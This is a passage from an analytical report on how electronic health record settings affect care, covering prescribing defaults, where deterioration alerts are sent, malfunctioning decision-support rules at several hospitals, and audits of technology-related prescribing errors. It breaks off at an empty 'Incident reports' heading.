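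Clinicians often don't notice that a default is influencing them. In a pilot study of a 15-pill default, *Implementing Electronic Health Record Default Settings to Reduce Opioid Overprescribing*, most prescribers were unaware of the change and said they based their decisions on the patient, even though 15-pill prescriptions became more common. In another trial, researchers changed opioid defaults in emergency departments without telling the clinicians, and the quantities prescribed still shifted, according to Healio's *Default EMR settings improve opioid prescribing practices* (2020). This weakens the case for relying on users to catch a bad setting, because they can't report an effect they don't notice.

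How much a default matters also depends on where in the task it applies. Penn Medicine tried two ways to get doctors to prescribe generic drugs. According to *Generic medication prescription rates after health system-wide redesign of default options* (2016), the first showed only generics in the search results and moved brand names to another tab, which raised generic prescribing by 5.4 percentage points. The second added a "dispense as written" box to the prescription screen and substituted the generic unless the doctor ticked it. Penn Medicine reports that the rate immediately rose from 75% to 98%. The comparison is loose because the two changes covered different groups of doctors. However, a doctor who searched for a familiar brand could get around the first default without thinking about generics, while getting around the second required deliberately ticking the box.

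A default can also shift some choices in the wrong direction. When two Pennsylvania emergency departments introduced a default of 10 opioid tablets, the share of prescriptions for exactly 10 rose from 20.6% to 43.3%, but Raban and colleagues note that the mean number of tablets did not change. This is probably because some prescribers who would have ordered fewer tablets ordered 10.

### Preselected orders inside an alert

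Preselected orders had much less effect in an alert for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how primary care doctors at 15 clinics responded to it. When a doctor opened the patient's chart, the alert appeared with a medicine and a blood test already ticked. The doctor had to accept the alert, postpone it to the next visit or give a reason for overriding it.

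The alert appeared 1,243 times. Doctors overrode it 59.6% of the time and postponed it 14.6% of the time. Accepting it moved the orders to a basket, where the doctor still had to sign them. Doctors signed about a third of the orders there for the blood test and for the two main types of new medicine, but only 12% to 14% of those for increases in an existing dose. Because doctors accepted so few alerts, only about 9% of all alerts led to a signed order for the blood test.

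Timing probably explains much of the difference between the blood pressure alert and the opioid and platelet defaults. A doctor who opens an opioid prescription has already decided to treat the pain, and the default fills in a detail. Doctors who received the blood pressure alert had to make a new decision before the visit had begun. One commented, "Never met him yet. This field is too early".

Even so, the alert seems to have worked. In the randomised trial that supplied these data, doctors who saw the alert took the recommended actions for 49.9% of patients, compared with 34.6% for doctors who did not see it, and their patients' blood pressure improved significantly more. Many doctors evidently dismissed the alert and then ordered the treatment later in the visit. An analyst who looked only at the override rate might have switched off a useful alert.

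The preselected orders also caused a few mistakes. Samal and colleagues checked eight prescriptions that doctors had later cancelled as errors and found that patients had pointed out the mistake in four. One patient had found losartan, a blood pressure drug, on her medication list and told the doctor she had never taken it. Four cases are too few to calculate a rate, and they exclude errors that no patient noticed.

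### Sending alerts to a response team or to the ward

Routing determines who receives an alert and what they have to do about it. Two large studies from 2026 took nearly opposite approaches. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* describes a study in *NEJM AI* by Rutgers University and RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group. It used the Epic Deterioration Index, the same score as Stanford's alert. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) covers DeepCARS, a score that uses four vital signs, at three South Korean hospitals. These hospitals could not afford a rapid response team, a group of critical care staff who come to the ward when a patient gets worse.

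| | RWJBarnabas | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals | 164,761 ward admissions in 3 hospitals |
| Threshold | 60 out of 100 | 90 at every hospital |
| Recipient | Rapid response team, by phone | Ward nurse and doctor, on the vital signs screen |
| Required response | The team assesses the patient | None |
| Comparison | Patients before the alert | Patients before the alert |
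| Deaths in hospital | 23.1% before, 18.6% after | 1.26% before, 1.05% after |
| Adjusted result | Odds of death 18% lower | Rate of death 15% lower |

A local committee chose the alert settings at RWJBarnabas. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the committee checked how often the alert went off and whether it picked the right patients, adjusted it because it was too sensitive, and set the highest tier at 60. It sent alerts to the rapid response team instead of the bedside nurse to reduce the nurses' workload and avoid delays. RWJBarnabas then tried the alert at its main hospital and three others before extending it to the rest.

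The 18% reduction is in the odds of death, though news reports often present it as 18% lower mortality. For a patient with a 23.1% risk of death, 18% lower odds mean a risk of about 19.8%, a relative reduction of about 14%. Raw mortality fell further, to 18.6%, so the patients in the later period were probably somewhat less likely to die anyway.

Routing plausibly contributed. The share of high-risk stays in which the rapid response team was called rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, as you would expect if its members got the alerts directly. But the hospitals also trained staff and added alerts in the record system, and the researchers credit the combination. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author, said the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". No hospital in the study sent the same alerts to bedside nurses for comparison, so the study can't show how much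 the choice of recipient mattered.

A comparison with earlier patients has other weaknesses. RWJBarnabas was still moving some of its hospitals to Epic's record system when the alert went live across the group in 2024. And if the programme led nurses to record vital signs more often, more patients with a brief, harmless spike would have crossed 60, which would lower the death rate among "high-risk" patients without saving anyone. Gallo and colleagues avoided most of these problems at Stanford by comparing patients whose scores fell just above and just below the threshold of 65. These patients should be much alike, except that only the first group triggered the alert. RWJBarnabas could make the same comparison at 60.

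The Korean result casts doubt on whether direct routing is essential. The hospitals had no response team and required no response, yet deaths fell by about the same proportion as at RWJBarnabas, and cardiac arrests on the wards fell by 21%. Either a passive display can work nearly as well as direct routing, or both results include improvements that would have happened anyway.

The Korean results suggest that the second explanation is at least partly right. An adjusted fall of 15% means about 170 fewer deaths than expected among the 93,828 later admissions, but only 1,240 of those admissions triggered an alert. If the alerts alone were responsible, they saved roughly one life for every seven patients flagged, which is a large effect for a displayed score. Staff could also see scores below 90, so the display may have helped patients who never triggered an alert. But doctors did not start critical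 care or stronger antibiotics significantly sooner after an alert than they had in the earlier period.

The three hospitals introduced the score at different times, which should help separate its effect from changes over time. But the main analysis did not adjust for calendar year, because the periods with and without the score overlapped so little. At one hospital, which supplied 44% of the later admissions, almost all of the later period coincided with the national disruption of Korean healthcare in 2024. When Kim and colleagues matched patients by hospital and year, deaths were still significantly lower, but the fall in cardiac arrests was no longer statistically significant. Several of the authors work for VUNO, the company that makes the score.

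All three hospitals used a threshold of 90, so the study also cannot show whether another threshold would have worked better. Kim and colleagues mention a randomised trial in which a different commercial score, also displayed with no required response, did not improve outcomes. They suggest that the score's weaker model, the pandemic and the way the hospitals introduced the score may explain this result.

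Smaller studies offer some support for sending alerts to a response team. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) reports that deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients to 147 among 2,263 after a British hospital began relaying abnormal vital signs automatically to its team. More patients had "do not resuscitate" orders in the second period, so the two groups may have differed. Duke University's health innovation institute, DIHI, describes an earlier alert at its own hospital that left ward nurses with alarm fatigue and did not reduce deaths or unplanned transfers to intensive care. That alert used a different score, so routing may not be why it failed.

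Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a study that came closer to separating the effect of the alert from that of the model. The same model produced alerts for 2,740 patients on four units in New York, but the hospital sent them to staff for only one of two groups. The researchers concluded that the alerts allowed earlier intervention. The study was not randomised, and it compared sending an alert with not sending one, so it does not show who should receive alerts.

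### A randomised test of a pharmacist option

A trial at the University of Michigan randomised a routing option. Smith, Lanham and colleagues (2024), in *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, built alerts for two blood thinners, apixaban and rivaroxaban. An alert appeared when a prescriber tried to sign an order that did not follow the drug's label, most often because the dose of apixaban was too low. The system randomly assigned each prescriber, at their first such order, to an alert with or without a button for referring the case to a pharmacist. The 134 prescribers split evenly between the two versions and encountered the alerts 243 times.

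Prescribers changed the prescription in 34.2% of those encounters. Smith and colleagues did not report whether the pharmacist button made a difference, because they designed the pilot to test the method and it was too small to compare the two versions. Every prescriber in the trial got some kind of alert, so the trial can't show how many would have corrected the dose without one. A larger trial with the same design could show whether routing matters.

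The pilot is more informative about how alerts go wrong. Several people had reviewed the alerts and prescribers had tested the designs, but one alert still told users to remove an interacting drug without giving them a button to do it. Sixteen alerts (6.6%) were false because part of the order, such as an instruction to take half a tablet, was in free text that the rule could not read. The record system also did not keep the original order when a prescriber changed it, so the team had to redesign its data collection to see what the alert had corrected. Smith and colleagues write that programming errors are "possible, and perhaps even likely" even after careful review. Hospital analysts with long queues of requests presumably make such errors too, since a research team made them despite this much scrutiny, but the pilot does not show how often.

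### The defaults that were there before

The teams in these studies picked a setting they wanted to improve, carefully designed a replacement and tracked the results. Their success rate is therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary settings cause harm. But the old defaults were once ordinary settings, and some of the studies contain indirect evidence of the effects those defaults had.

An emergency department in Memphis had set its default for a common opioid at 20 tablets to make prescribing faster. In 2018 it removed the default, so prescribers had to enter a number themselves. Lord, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults*, compared 2,468 prescriptions from the four months before and the four months after the change. The median fell from 20 tablets to 12 and the mean from 18.2 to 15.4. They conclude that the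 old default may have led prescribers to give more than they thought necessary. There was no comparison group, and attention to opioids was growing nationally, so removing the default may account for only part of the fall. Surgical residents barely changed what they prescribed, either because 20 had become a habit or because it suited their patients.

Another old default in Raban and colleagues' review had an even larger effect. When a hospital's order form included continuous heart monitoring by default, doctors ordered it for 79.1% of patients. After the hospital removed the default, they ordered it for 21.3%. If the form caused the whole difference, more than half of the patients had been monitored only because of the default.

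These examples make it likely that some ordinary defaults cause waste or harm for years before anyone tests them. They don't show what share of defaults do, because the teams chose settings they already suspected. Estimating that share would require testing a random sample of the settings in a live system, each against a reasonable alternative, which none of these studies attempted.

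## Alert logs and malfunction cases: how local rules break

Trials and before-and-after studies test settings that a hospital changed on purpose. Local rules also break when nobody intends to change what they do, and the main evidence of how this happens comes from alert logs, which record every firing (each time an alert appears). Researchers look for sudden jumps and drops in the number of firings and then try to find the cause. They use the term "CDS malfunction" for an event in which clinical decision support (CDS) does not work as designed or expected. Almost all the alerts in these studies are plain rules, but a machine-learning score that reads the same drug codes and test results could lose its data in the same ways.

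### Four malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital

Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, traced four malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital, which then used a record system it had built itself.

The first concerned amiodarone, a heart rhythm drug that often disturbs the thyroid. An alert suggested a thyroid test for patients who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. The rule identified amiodarone by an internal code, 40. In November 2009 the code changed to 7099, but nobody updated the rule. Patients already on the drug kept the old code in their records, so the alert still worked for them. It failed only for new patients, who would not have triggered it in their first year anyway. The number of alerts therefore looked normal for a year and then fell slowly as new patients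 replaced old ones. In February 2013, one of the researchers was demonstrating the system and could not get the alert to appear for several test patients. Staff fixed the rule the next day.

The team then charted how often each of the 201 active alerts fired. An alert that reminded doctors to test two-year-olds for lead abruptly began firing less often in 2009, then stopped, and resumed in 2011. Someone had added conditions for gender and smoking status to the rule without choosing a value for either. The software treated the empty conditions as false, so no child could meet the rule. The researchers suspect that a knowledge engineer, the Brigham's term for the staff who maintain rules, had meant to edit a different rule. Someone later removed the two conditions, and neither change was recorded.

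The third malfunction followed a software upgrade. Programmers had added a command to stop variable names in different parts of the reminder code from clashing, and they expected no change in how reminders worked. But reminders appeared for the wrong patients throughout the system. For example, reminders for a mammogram and a Pap smear appeared in the record of a healthy two-month-old boy.

The fourth involved an alert that recommends aspirin or another antiplatelet drug for patients with coronary artery disease who are not taking one. The rule relied on a separate service to identify antiplatelet drugs. After a server restart, a database fault made the service classify no drugs as antiplatelets, so the alert also appeared for patients already taking aspirin.

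| Alert | Duration of the fault | Expected firings | Actual firings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test with amiodarone | 39 months | 33,293 | 23,519 | 9,774 missed |
| Lead test at age two | 850 days | not reported | not reported | 176,708 missed |
| All alerts after the upgrade | A few days | 380,835 | 1,240,017 | 859,182 extra |
| Antiplatelet drug | 19 days | 24,751 | 94,343 | 69,592 extra |

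### Estimating the alerts that never appeared

A log contains no entry for an alert that failed to appear, so the researchers had to estimate the missed firings. They took the days when an alert was working, both before and after the fault, and fitted a straight line to the daily counts, with an adjustment for weekends, when far fewer alerts appear. They then used the line to predict the counts during the fault and subtracted the actual ones:

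$$\text{missed firings} = \sum_{d \,\in\, \text{fault}} \left( a + b\,d + c\,w_d - y_d \right)$$

Here $d$ is the date as a day number, $w_d$ is 1 at weekends and 0 on weekdays, and $y_d$ is the actual number of firings that day. The values of $a$, $b$ and $c$ come from the days when the alert worked. For the two malfunctions that produced extra alerts, the result is negative, and its size is the excess.

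By this estimate, the thyroid alert missed 29% of its expected firings. The true figure may be somewhat lower. When staff repaired the rule, the alert appeared for every patient whose test was overdue, which probably raised the count above its usual level for a while. The model treats those days as normal, so it may predict too many firings for the period of the fault. The published estimates also don't include a margin of error.

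Missed firings outnumber affected patients because one patient can trigger the same alert many times. At the Brigham, the system regenerated alerts whenever a new user opened the chart or someone changed it, so one child could trigger several in a visit. The lead alert missed about 208 firings a day, which would be about 42 children if each would have triggered it five times. Some of them probably had the test anyway, since Massachusetts law requires regular lead testing and the alerts for children aged one, three and four still worked. The researchers did not count how many children or amiodarone patients went untested, so the harm is unknown.

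### Which of the four were configuration failures

The Brigham built its own record system, so in the test for attributing failures, its programmers have to count as the vendor and its knowledge engineers as the configuration staff.

The amiodarone alert failed because of its configuration. Staff could edit the rule, the software looked for code 40 as the rule specified, and adding the new code solved the problem. The alert never appeared, so doctors can't be at fault for how they responded to it.

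The lead alert was also mostly a configuration failure, since removing two conditions fixed it. Question 2, whether the software carried out the configuration as entered, is harder to answer here because nothing specified how the software should handle an empty condition. A better editing tool would have blocked users from saving one, so the product made a simple slip much more damaging.

The upgrade fails question 1, because only programmers could change the faulty code. Nobody had configured anything wrongly.

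The antiplatelet alert was not a configuration failure either, though this case is less clear. The rule was sound, but it used a service whose database was faulty. Staff could have avoided the service by listing every antiplatelet drug in the rule itself. But someone would then have had to update the list whenever a drug or code changed, and the amiodarone alert failed because nobody did that. A fixed list therefore probably doesn't meet the requirement in question 3 for an alternative that would not cause comparable failures elsewhere.

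Two of the four malfunctions were configuration faults. Those two suppressed alerts and lasted for years, while the other two produced extra alerts and ended within weeks because users complained. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but it makes sense that faults users don't notice would last longer.

### A survey of 29 medical information officers

Wright and colleagues surveyed the mailing list of a professional association for chief medical information officers to find out whether other hospitals had similar problems. Of the 29 who replied, 27 (93%) had seen at least one malfunction at their organisation, and 19 had them at least once a year. The most common causes were upgrades of the record system and changes to codes or data fields, each reported by 18 respondents. Twelve said someone had switched a rule on or off by accident. Eighteen had little or no confidence that their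 checks would catch every malfunction before it reached users.

The sample was small and not representative, and officers who had had trouble with alerts had more reason to reply. But respondents could report only the malfunctions they knew about, and the Brigham had been unaware of two of its own for years. The survey is decent evidence that malfunctions are not limited to the Brigham or to home-made software. Of the 50 people from healthcare providers who had posted most recently to the mailing list, 49 worked at organisations with a commercial record system. The 93% is not a failure rate, because an organisation that once had a single broken rule counts the same as one with dozens.

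### The causes of 68 malfunctions

*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) reports that similar malfunctions recur across organisations and record systems. Its 68 cases came from 14 American sites, most of which used commercial systems. The largest group of cases came from 92 interviews with analysts, committee members, executives and clinicians at five of the sites. The others came from an online form, charts of alert firings, and comments users typed when overriding alerts.

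Wright and colleagues (2018) sorted the cases by what caused the fault, how people discovered it, when it began, and how it affected the alert. In 37 cases the rule had been faulty since it went live, and in 31 it had worked at first. In 33 cases the alert appeared when it should not have, and in 18 it failed to appear. In another 14 it showed the wrong text or suggested the wrong action, and in 3 it slowed the record system down.

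The last two columns of the table below are additions to the published counts. They show which causes are attributed to local staff under a narrow and a broad reading.

| Cause | Cases | Example | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build error | 14 | An analyst enters a minimum age of 10 instead of 16 | Yes | Yes |
| Conceptualization error | 11 | A rule meant to cover all heparins leaves out one type | Yes | Yes |
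| New code, concept or term | 10 | A rule omits a new brand of an epilepsy drug | No | Yes |
| Defect in the EHR software | 10 | An import routine scrambles diagnosis codes | No | No |
| Move between copies of the system | 7 | An untested rule goes live along with a tested package | No | Yes |
| New value | 6 | Stored weights change from pounds to kilograms | No | Yes |
| External service | 4 | A drug-classification service stops working | No | No |
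| Text does not match the rule | 3 | The alert gives a reason that is untrue for some patients | Yes | Yes |
| Accidental switching on or off | 2 | Nobody turns on the flu vaccine alert for the season | Yes | Yes |
| Unnoticed reuse of a component | 1 | A correction to a shared list breaks a second rule | Yes | Yes |
| **Total** | **68** | | **31 (46%)** | **54 (79%)** |

The narrow reading covers only mistakes in designing, writing or editing a rule, or in turning it on or off. The broad reading also covers cases where staff failed to keep a rule working when codes or values changed, or when they moved it from one copy of the system to another.

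The broad reading fits the attribution test better, because staff could have prevented most of the 23 additional failures by updating a rule, list or data connection. But some of them may not be local failures. For example, a few rules became corrupted during transfer from the test copy to production, and if the vendor's transfer tool corrupted them, the fault lies in the product. The local share of these 68 cases is therefore probably between 46% and 79%, and closer to the upper figure.

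Local errors can come from people other than the analyst. In the heparin example, a clinical expert left the missing type out of the specification, and the rule matched what was specified. More careful analysts would not have prevented that error, although a second clinician reviewing the design might have.

These percentages also depend on how the researchers collected their cases. Sites volunteered most of them, and users reported more than half of the faults, which favours faults that annoy people. The researchers left out errors that staff caught before launch unless a defect in the EHR software caused them, which makes the local share look smaller. A case collection this large can show which kinds of failure are common, but the exact percentages could easily differ in a random sample.

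The definition of a malfunction leaves out many of the failures that thresholds and defaults cause. If a committee chooses a high threshold and the alert then misses most patients with sepsis, the alert is working as designed. The 68 cases therefore provide little evidence of how often hospitals choose settings badly, and more evidence of how often a rule fails to do what its designers wanted.

### Drug lists that ignore how patients take the drug

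Design errors involving a drug's route of administration are common enough to have their own case series. The route is how a drug enters the body, for example as a tablet, an injection or an eye drop. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine malfunctions that arose because a rule or value set handled the route wrongly. A value set is a list of codes that stand for one clinical idea, such as "drugs that help people stop smoking", and many rules rely on one.

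Several organisations had alerts recommending beta-blockers for certain heart patients who were not taking one. Their lists of beta-blockers included timolol eye drops, which treat glaucoma. A heart patient who used the drops appeared to be taking a beta-blocker, so the alert did not fire.

A list can also become wrong without anyone editing it. One organisation's smoking alert checked for varenicline, which was originally available only as a tablet. In 2021 the US regulator approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. The record system automatically added the spray to the list because it had the same ingredient, and smokers who used the spray stopped triggering the alert. One of the researchers discovered the problem after seeing a Facebook advertisement for the spray.

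Restricting rules by route does not always help. Another organisation's duplicate-treatment alert ignored pairs of drugs given by different routes. This was sensible for an antifungal shampoo and an antifungal tablet, but it also suppressed the alert when a patient received both an oral and an injected blood thinner. The researchers recommend handling such exceptions drug by drug instead of through one setting for the whole record system. If a system offers only the one setting, the fault lies in the product under question 3 of the attribution test, because either value would cause failures.

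User comments exposed three of the nine malfunctions, all three of which caused false alarms. One doctor who received a reminder to monitor blood levels of cyclosporine, an immune-suppressing drug, replied that the patient was using eye drops and called the alert a "stupid EPIC reminder". As far as the case descriptions show, user comments did not expose any of the three malfunctions that suppressed alerts.

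The researchers found that lists containing both a whole-body and a local form of the same drug are often wrong. An analyst can search for such lists with a single query, so this is one of the easier checks to run.

### How often rules break

Calculating a failure rate requires a count of the rules that could have failed. The closest estimate comes from *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, 2017). The study covered five years of logs for 226 alerts in the Epic record system at Oregon Health & Science University. One researcher charted every alert and marked 21 with unusual patterns. After checking build records and talking to analysts and pharmacists, the team confirmed four malfunctions, explained eight patterns as expected changes, and could not classify the other nine.

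Three of the confirmed malfunctions were clearly configuration failures:

- **A blood thinner order.** The hospital wanted doctors to order enoxaparin through a form that recorded who was managing the treatment. Staff had created a dummy entry for the drug, and selecting it triggered an alert that sent doctors to the form. During routine maintenance, the pharmacy put the real drug entry in the search list. Doctors began selecting that instead, and monthly firings fell from between 60 and about 100 to fewer than 10.
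- **Flu vaccination before discharge.** An analyst had to switch the alert on by hand each season. In two seasons that analyst was on leave, and nobody else did it.
- **Height measurements for cancer patients.** Doctors need a patient's height to calculate many chemotherapy doses. The alert applied to a department that no longer existed in the record system, so it stopped appearing.

In the fourth case, in October 2010, staff changed a rule about antiplatelet drugs so that another kind of blood thinner would also suppress the alert. The number of alerts should have fallen, but it at least doubled, and nobody could explain why. Kassakian and colleagues class all four cases as failures of knowledge management, meaning the upkeep of rules and lists. The fourth is undetermined under the attribution test because it is impossible to say whether the software carried out the edit as entered.

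The study found no vendor faults, which is also unsurprising because the researchers chose alerts that the hospital built and maintained itself. They left out drug-interaction checks and other vendor content.

The 226 alerts had been active for a combined 8,300 months. Four confirmed malfunctions in that time would work out to about 1.3 a year for a hospital running all 226 alerts. If the nine unclassified patterns were also malfunctions, the rate would be about 4.2 a year. Neither users nor analysts had noticed any of the four confirmed malfunctions before the study.

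Even the higher figure may be too low. A rule that has been wrong since its first day produces no sudden change in the chart, and more than half of the 68 malfunctions in the larger collection were of that kind. The study also covered only alerts that were still active, so it missed any that staff had retired because they didn't work.

Closer inspection finds many more faults. *Applying an Empirical Taxonomy to Alert Malfunctions in a Pragmatic Trial*, published in October 2025, reports eight malfunctions in the development and use of a single alert, the one for kidney disease and high blood pressure that improved patients' blood pressure in a randomised trial. Most were conceptualization and build errors, and the team found their causes mainly through doctors' feedback and chart reviews. An alert can evidently have several faults and still do more good than harm. The number of malfunctions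 a hospital knows about may therefore depend more on how closely it checks its rules than on how well it configures them.

There is much less evidence about harm. *A scoping review of rule-based clinical decision support malfunctions* (2024) found 130 malfunctions in 28 articles, which described a possible effect on patient care for only 29 of them (22%). The studies also overlap, so adding their counts together would overstate the evidence. Examples in the collection of 68 closely match the Brigham's lead and antiplatelet alerts and Oregon's flu alert, and the series on drug routes drew partly on the same database.

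### Alerts that work as entered and still fail

The Mayo Clinic searched for malfunctioning alerts by looking at overrides instead of changes in alert firing. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* covers its hospitals from January to June 2023 and defines malfunction more broadly, to include any undesired output during clinical work. Of about 1,500 interruptive alerts, 11 accounted for nearly half of all overrides. The count excluded warnings about drug interactions and drug allergies.

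Users had been overriding eight of the 11 alerts at a steady rate. A panel of more than 30 clinicians, analysts and managers attributed the overrides to poor design for three alerts, regulatory requirements for four and overlapping work for one. One of the badly designed alerts prompted nurses to request a suicide assessment. It responded to diagnoses such as depression anywhere on a patient's long-term problem list, even those unrelated to the admission, and nurses could not act on it from within the alert. They took no action on 98% of the 141,431 alerts it generated.

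As in the blood pressure trial, some users may have dismissed the alert and done the task later. But an alert about suicide risk that nurses dismiss 98% of the time is a weak safeguard, even if the software works perfectly. The four regulatory alerts are harder to attribute. Analysts could not have removed the pop-ups if the regulations require them, but the hospital could have chosen a less disruptive reminder if the regulations require only that staff complete the task. It is unclear from the panel's brief comments which is the case.

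The other three alerts had risen sharply during the six months. The review investigated one, which warned that a patient with an infection was not under the right isolation precautions. It rose in April 2023, around the time Mayo ended universal masking for COVID-19, and eventually accounted for almost 10% of all overrides. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no recent change to it.

The alert had originally given infection control staff a list of patients to check. Mayo later changed it to interrupt nurses and doctors as well. At the hospital with the most overrides, many nurses were new and saw this kind of surveillance as someone else's job. The reviewers recommended sending the alert only to infection control staff, without a pop-up.

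Under the attribution test, this was a configuration failure, because the hospital chose the recipients and could have chosen better ones. Someone searching for coding errors could easily miss it, because the rule did what staff had entered and the problem became serious only when a policy outside the record system changed.

### How hospitals find broken rules

Users discovered 37 of the 68 malfunctions that Wright and colleagues (2018) collected, more than any other method found. Users are much better at reporting false alarms than at reporting alerts that fail to appear. In one case, a service that checked the suitability of imaging orders lost its connection for four days. An alert that normally appeared more than 1,000 times a day disappeared, and nobody complained. Automated monitoring caught the fault because the count had fallen to zero.

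The people who could fix a problem may also not hear about it from users. At the Brigham, users often knew about malfunctions while the hospital's safety leaders and software developers mostly did not.

Charts of alert firings revealed 17 of the 68 cases and all four malfunctions confirmed in Oregon. They work best when an alert suddenly stops or surges. They are poor at showing a slow decline, like that of the amiodarone alert, and can't show that a rule has been wrong from the start. The eight Mayo alerts whose firings hardly changed would also have looked normal.

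Checking hundreds of charts by eye is slow, so Kassakian and colleagues tested a partly automatic method called a control chart. It marks a week or month as unusual if an alert's count is more than three standard deviations from its average. For counts of this kind, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the average, so an alert that averages 100 firings a month would have limits of about 70 and 130. Further tests detect smaller but persistent changes, such as eight counts in a row on the same side of the average.

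The method could handle only 154 of the 226 alerts, because the others had no stable period to serve as a baseline. It flagged 18 of the 19 alerts in this group that the researcher had considered unusual, along with 44 that had looked normal. These 62 made up 40% of the group, and only three were confirmed malfunctions. Nobody investigated the 44, so some may have been real faults. Still, a busy analyst might soon start ignoring the monitoring, much as doctors ignore pop-up alerts.

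More advanced statistical methods may do better. *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* describes an earlier comparison in which six methods all detected known malfunctions in four decision-support systems. This only modestly supports using such methods in daily work, because detecting known faults is easier than finding new ones without raising many false alarms.

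Staff need a record of past rule changes to explain odd patterns in a chart. The Brigham's knowledge engineers were supposed to log every edit by hand, but the log contained no change to the lead rule after 2006. A software fault had scrambled the order of edits in the automatic log, so the researchers had to retrieve old backup tapes to see what the rule had looked like. In Oregon, each edit overwrote the previous version of a rule, which helps explain why nine patterns remained unexplained. Epic's system could keep old versions, so the history was missing partly because of how the hospital used the system.

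Staff can catch some faults earlier with regression tests, which they repeat after a change to check that everything that worked before still works. The Brigham had no such tests for rules that nobody had meant to edit. At UT Southwestern, Basit and colleagues wrote the intended settings of their swallowing-test alert in tables, and a program compared these with the settings stored in the record system. An analyst took 15 to 60 minutes to fill in a table. The hospital's full set of tests for its live system made 6,126 such comparisons in under three minutes.

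A test like this would probably have caught the stray conditions in the Brigham's lead rule, because the stored rule no longer matched its specification. It would have missed the amiodarone fault, because that rule never changed. Invented test patients can reveal such a fault, as the 2013 demonstration did, but only if their records contain the new drug code. A test patient set up before November 2009 would still have triggered the alert.

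Comparing settings with a specification also can't reveal errors in the specification. The Dallas alert could pass every test while missing as-needed medicines, because the tests had the same omission as the rule. The team noticed only in silent mode, when the alert fired less often than it should have. Basit and colleagues showed that a hospital can run such tests on a commercial record system at little cost, but they did not measure whether testing reduced the number of broken rules.

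## Incident reports, error audits and simulated orders: how large a share is configuration

Alert logs show how local rules break, but to estimate what share of failures comes from configuration, researchers have to trace each failure back to its cause. Some studies check every prescription in a sample for errors, while others classify the incident reports that hospital staff chose to file. Their estimates of configuration's share range from under 2% to about 23%, and they differ mostly because the studies counted different things.

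### Audits of prescriptions in Australian hospitals

Westbrook, Baysari and colleagues (2013), in *The safety of electronic prescribing*, audited 629 admissions at two teaching hospitals in Sydney, on average 18 weeks after each hospital introduced electronic prescribing. Three pharmacists from outside the hospitals checked the medication charts daily and found 1,164 errors. They classed 493 of these (42.4%) as system-related, meaning that the software had very probably contributed to the error and another cause, such as not knowing the drug, was unlikely.

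Only 8 of the 493 (1.6%) came from a mistake in an order sentence, a prewritten prescription that specifies details such as the drug, strength and dose. All eight occurred at the hospital that used Cerner's software, which encouraged doctors to pick from these sentences. At the other hospital, which used MedChart, most doctors built each order themselves. Cerner's software contained thousands of order sentences, so eight faulty ones is a low error rate, but they had passed what Westbrook and colleagues call "a rigorous internal process of hospital review".

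The software also prevented about 299 errors per 100 admissions, far more than the 78 it introduced. Only 11 of the 493 system-related errors were potentially serious.

The same research group later extended its list of causes, using errors from a children's hospital in Sydney. *Understanding prescribing errors for system optimisation* (Raban, Merchant and colleagues, 2024) presents the result, the Technology-Related Error Mechanism classification. Its first category, "incorrect system configuration or system malfunction", is too broad to measure configuration failures alone, because it also includes software that malfunctions and software that lacks a needed function. Under the attribution test, only incorrect configuration is the hospital's own failure.

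Counting software limits together with local configuration faults can greatly change the result. In the 2013 audit, software limits caused 33 errors. Adding those to the eight faulty order sentences would have raised the "configuration" share from 1.6% to 8.3%, with no change in what local staff had done.

*Longitudinal study of the manifestations and mechanisms of technology-related prescribing errors* (Raban, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2024) applied the classification at a children's hospital over four years. It covered only errors that could have caused at least moderate harm. Of 1,315 such errors, 428 (32.5%) were technology-related. The most common causes were new ways of working, a mix of paper and electronic prescribing, mistakes in editing an order, and wrong choices from a menu. Configuration and malfunction together ranked below all four. The leading causes changed little over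 the years, so there is no sign that configuration became one of them.

The share of errors that were technology-related did change. The rates below are per 100 medication orders, and the column for other errors is calculated from the published counts.

| Time since launch | Orders reviewed | Technology-related errors | Other errors | Technology-related share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 70 days (2016) | 15,844 | 1.47 | 3.23 | 31.3% |
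| 1 year (2017) | 8,882 | 0.87 | 2.50 | 25.8% |
| 4 years (2020) | 10,596 | 1.11 | 1.45 | 43.4% |

The share was highest after four years because other errors had fallen by more than half, while the rate of technology-related errors was not significantly different from the rate at launch. A rising share can therefore mean that a hospital has become better at preventing other errors. It is still discouraging that four years of upgrades and adjustments did not bring a lasting reduction in technology-related errors. Raban and colleagues suggest that the hospital's system managers may not have been able to see these errors, and that each year's new junior doctors have to learn the software.

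A related audit, *High-risk medicines and technology-related prescribing errors in 2 pediatric hospitals* (2026), covered medicines such as insulin and blood thinners at two children's hospitals in 2020. It found that 378 of 1,589 errors (23.8%) were technology-related, and workflow problems were again the most common cause.

These audits do not classify an error as technology-related when the software failed to prevent it because it lacked decision support. At the children's hospital in the four-year study, for example, the system checked for drug interactions only at the "severe-contraindicated" level. If a doctor prescribed two drugs with a milder but still harmful interaction, no warning would appear, and the audit would not count the error as technology-related. Choosing which warnings to show is one of the main decisions configuration staff make, but these figures barely reflect it.

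### Incident reports

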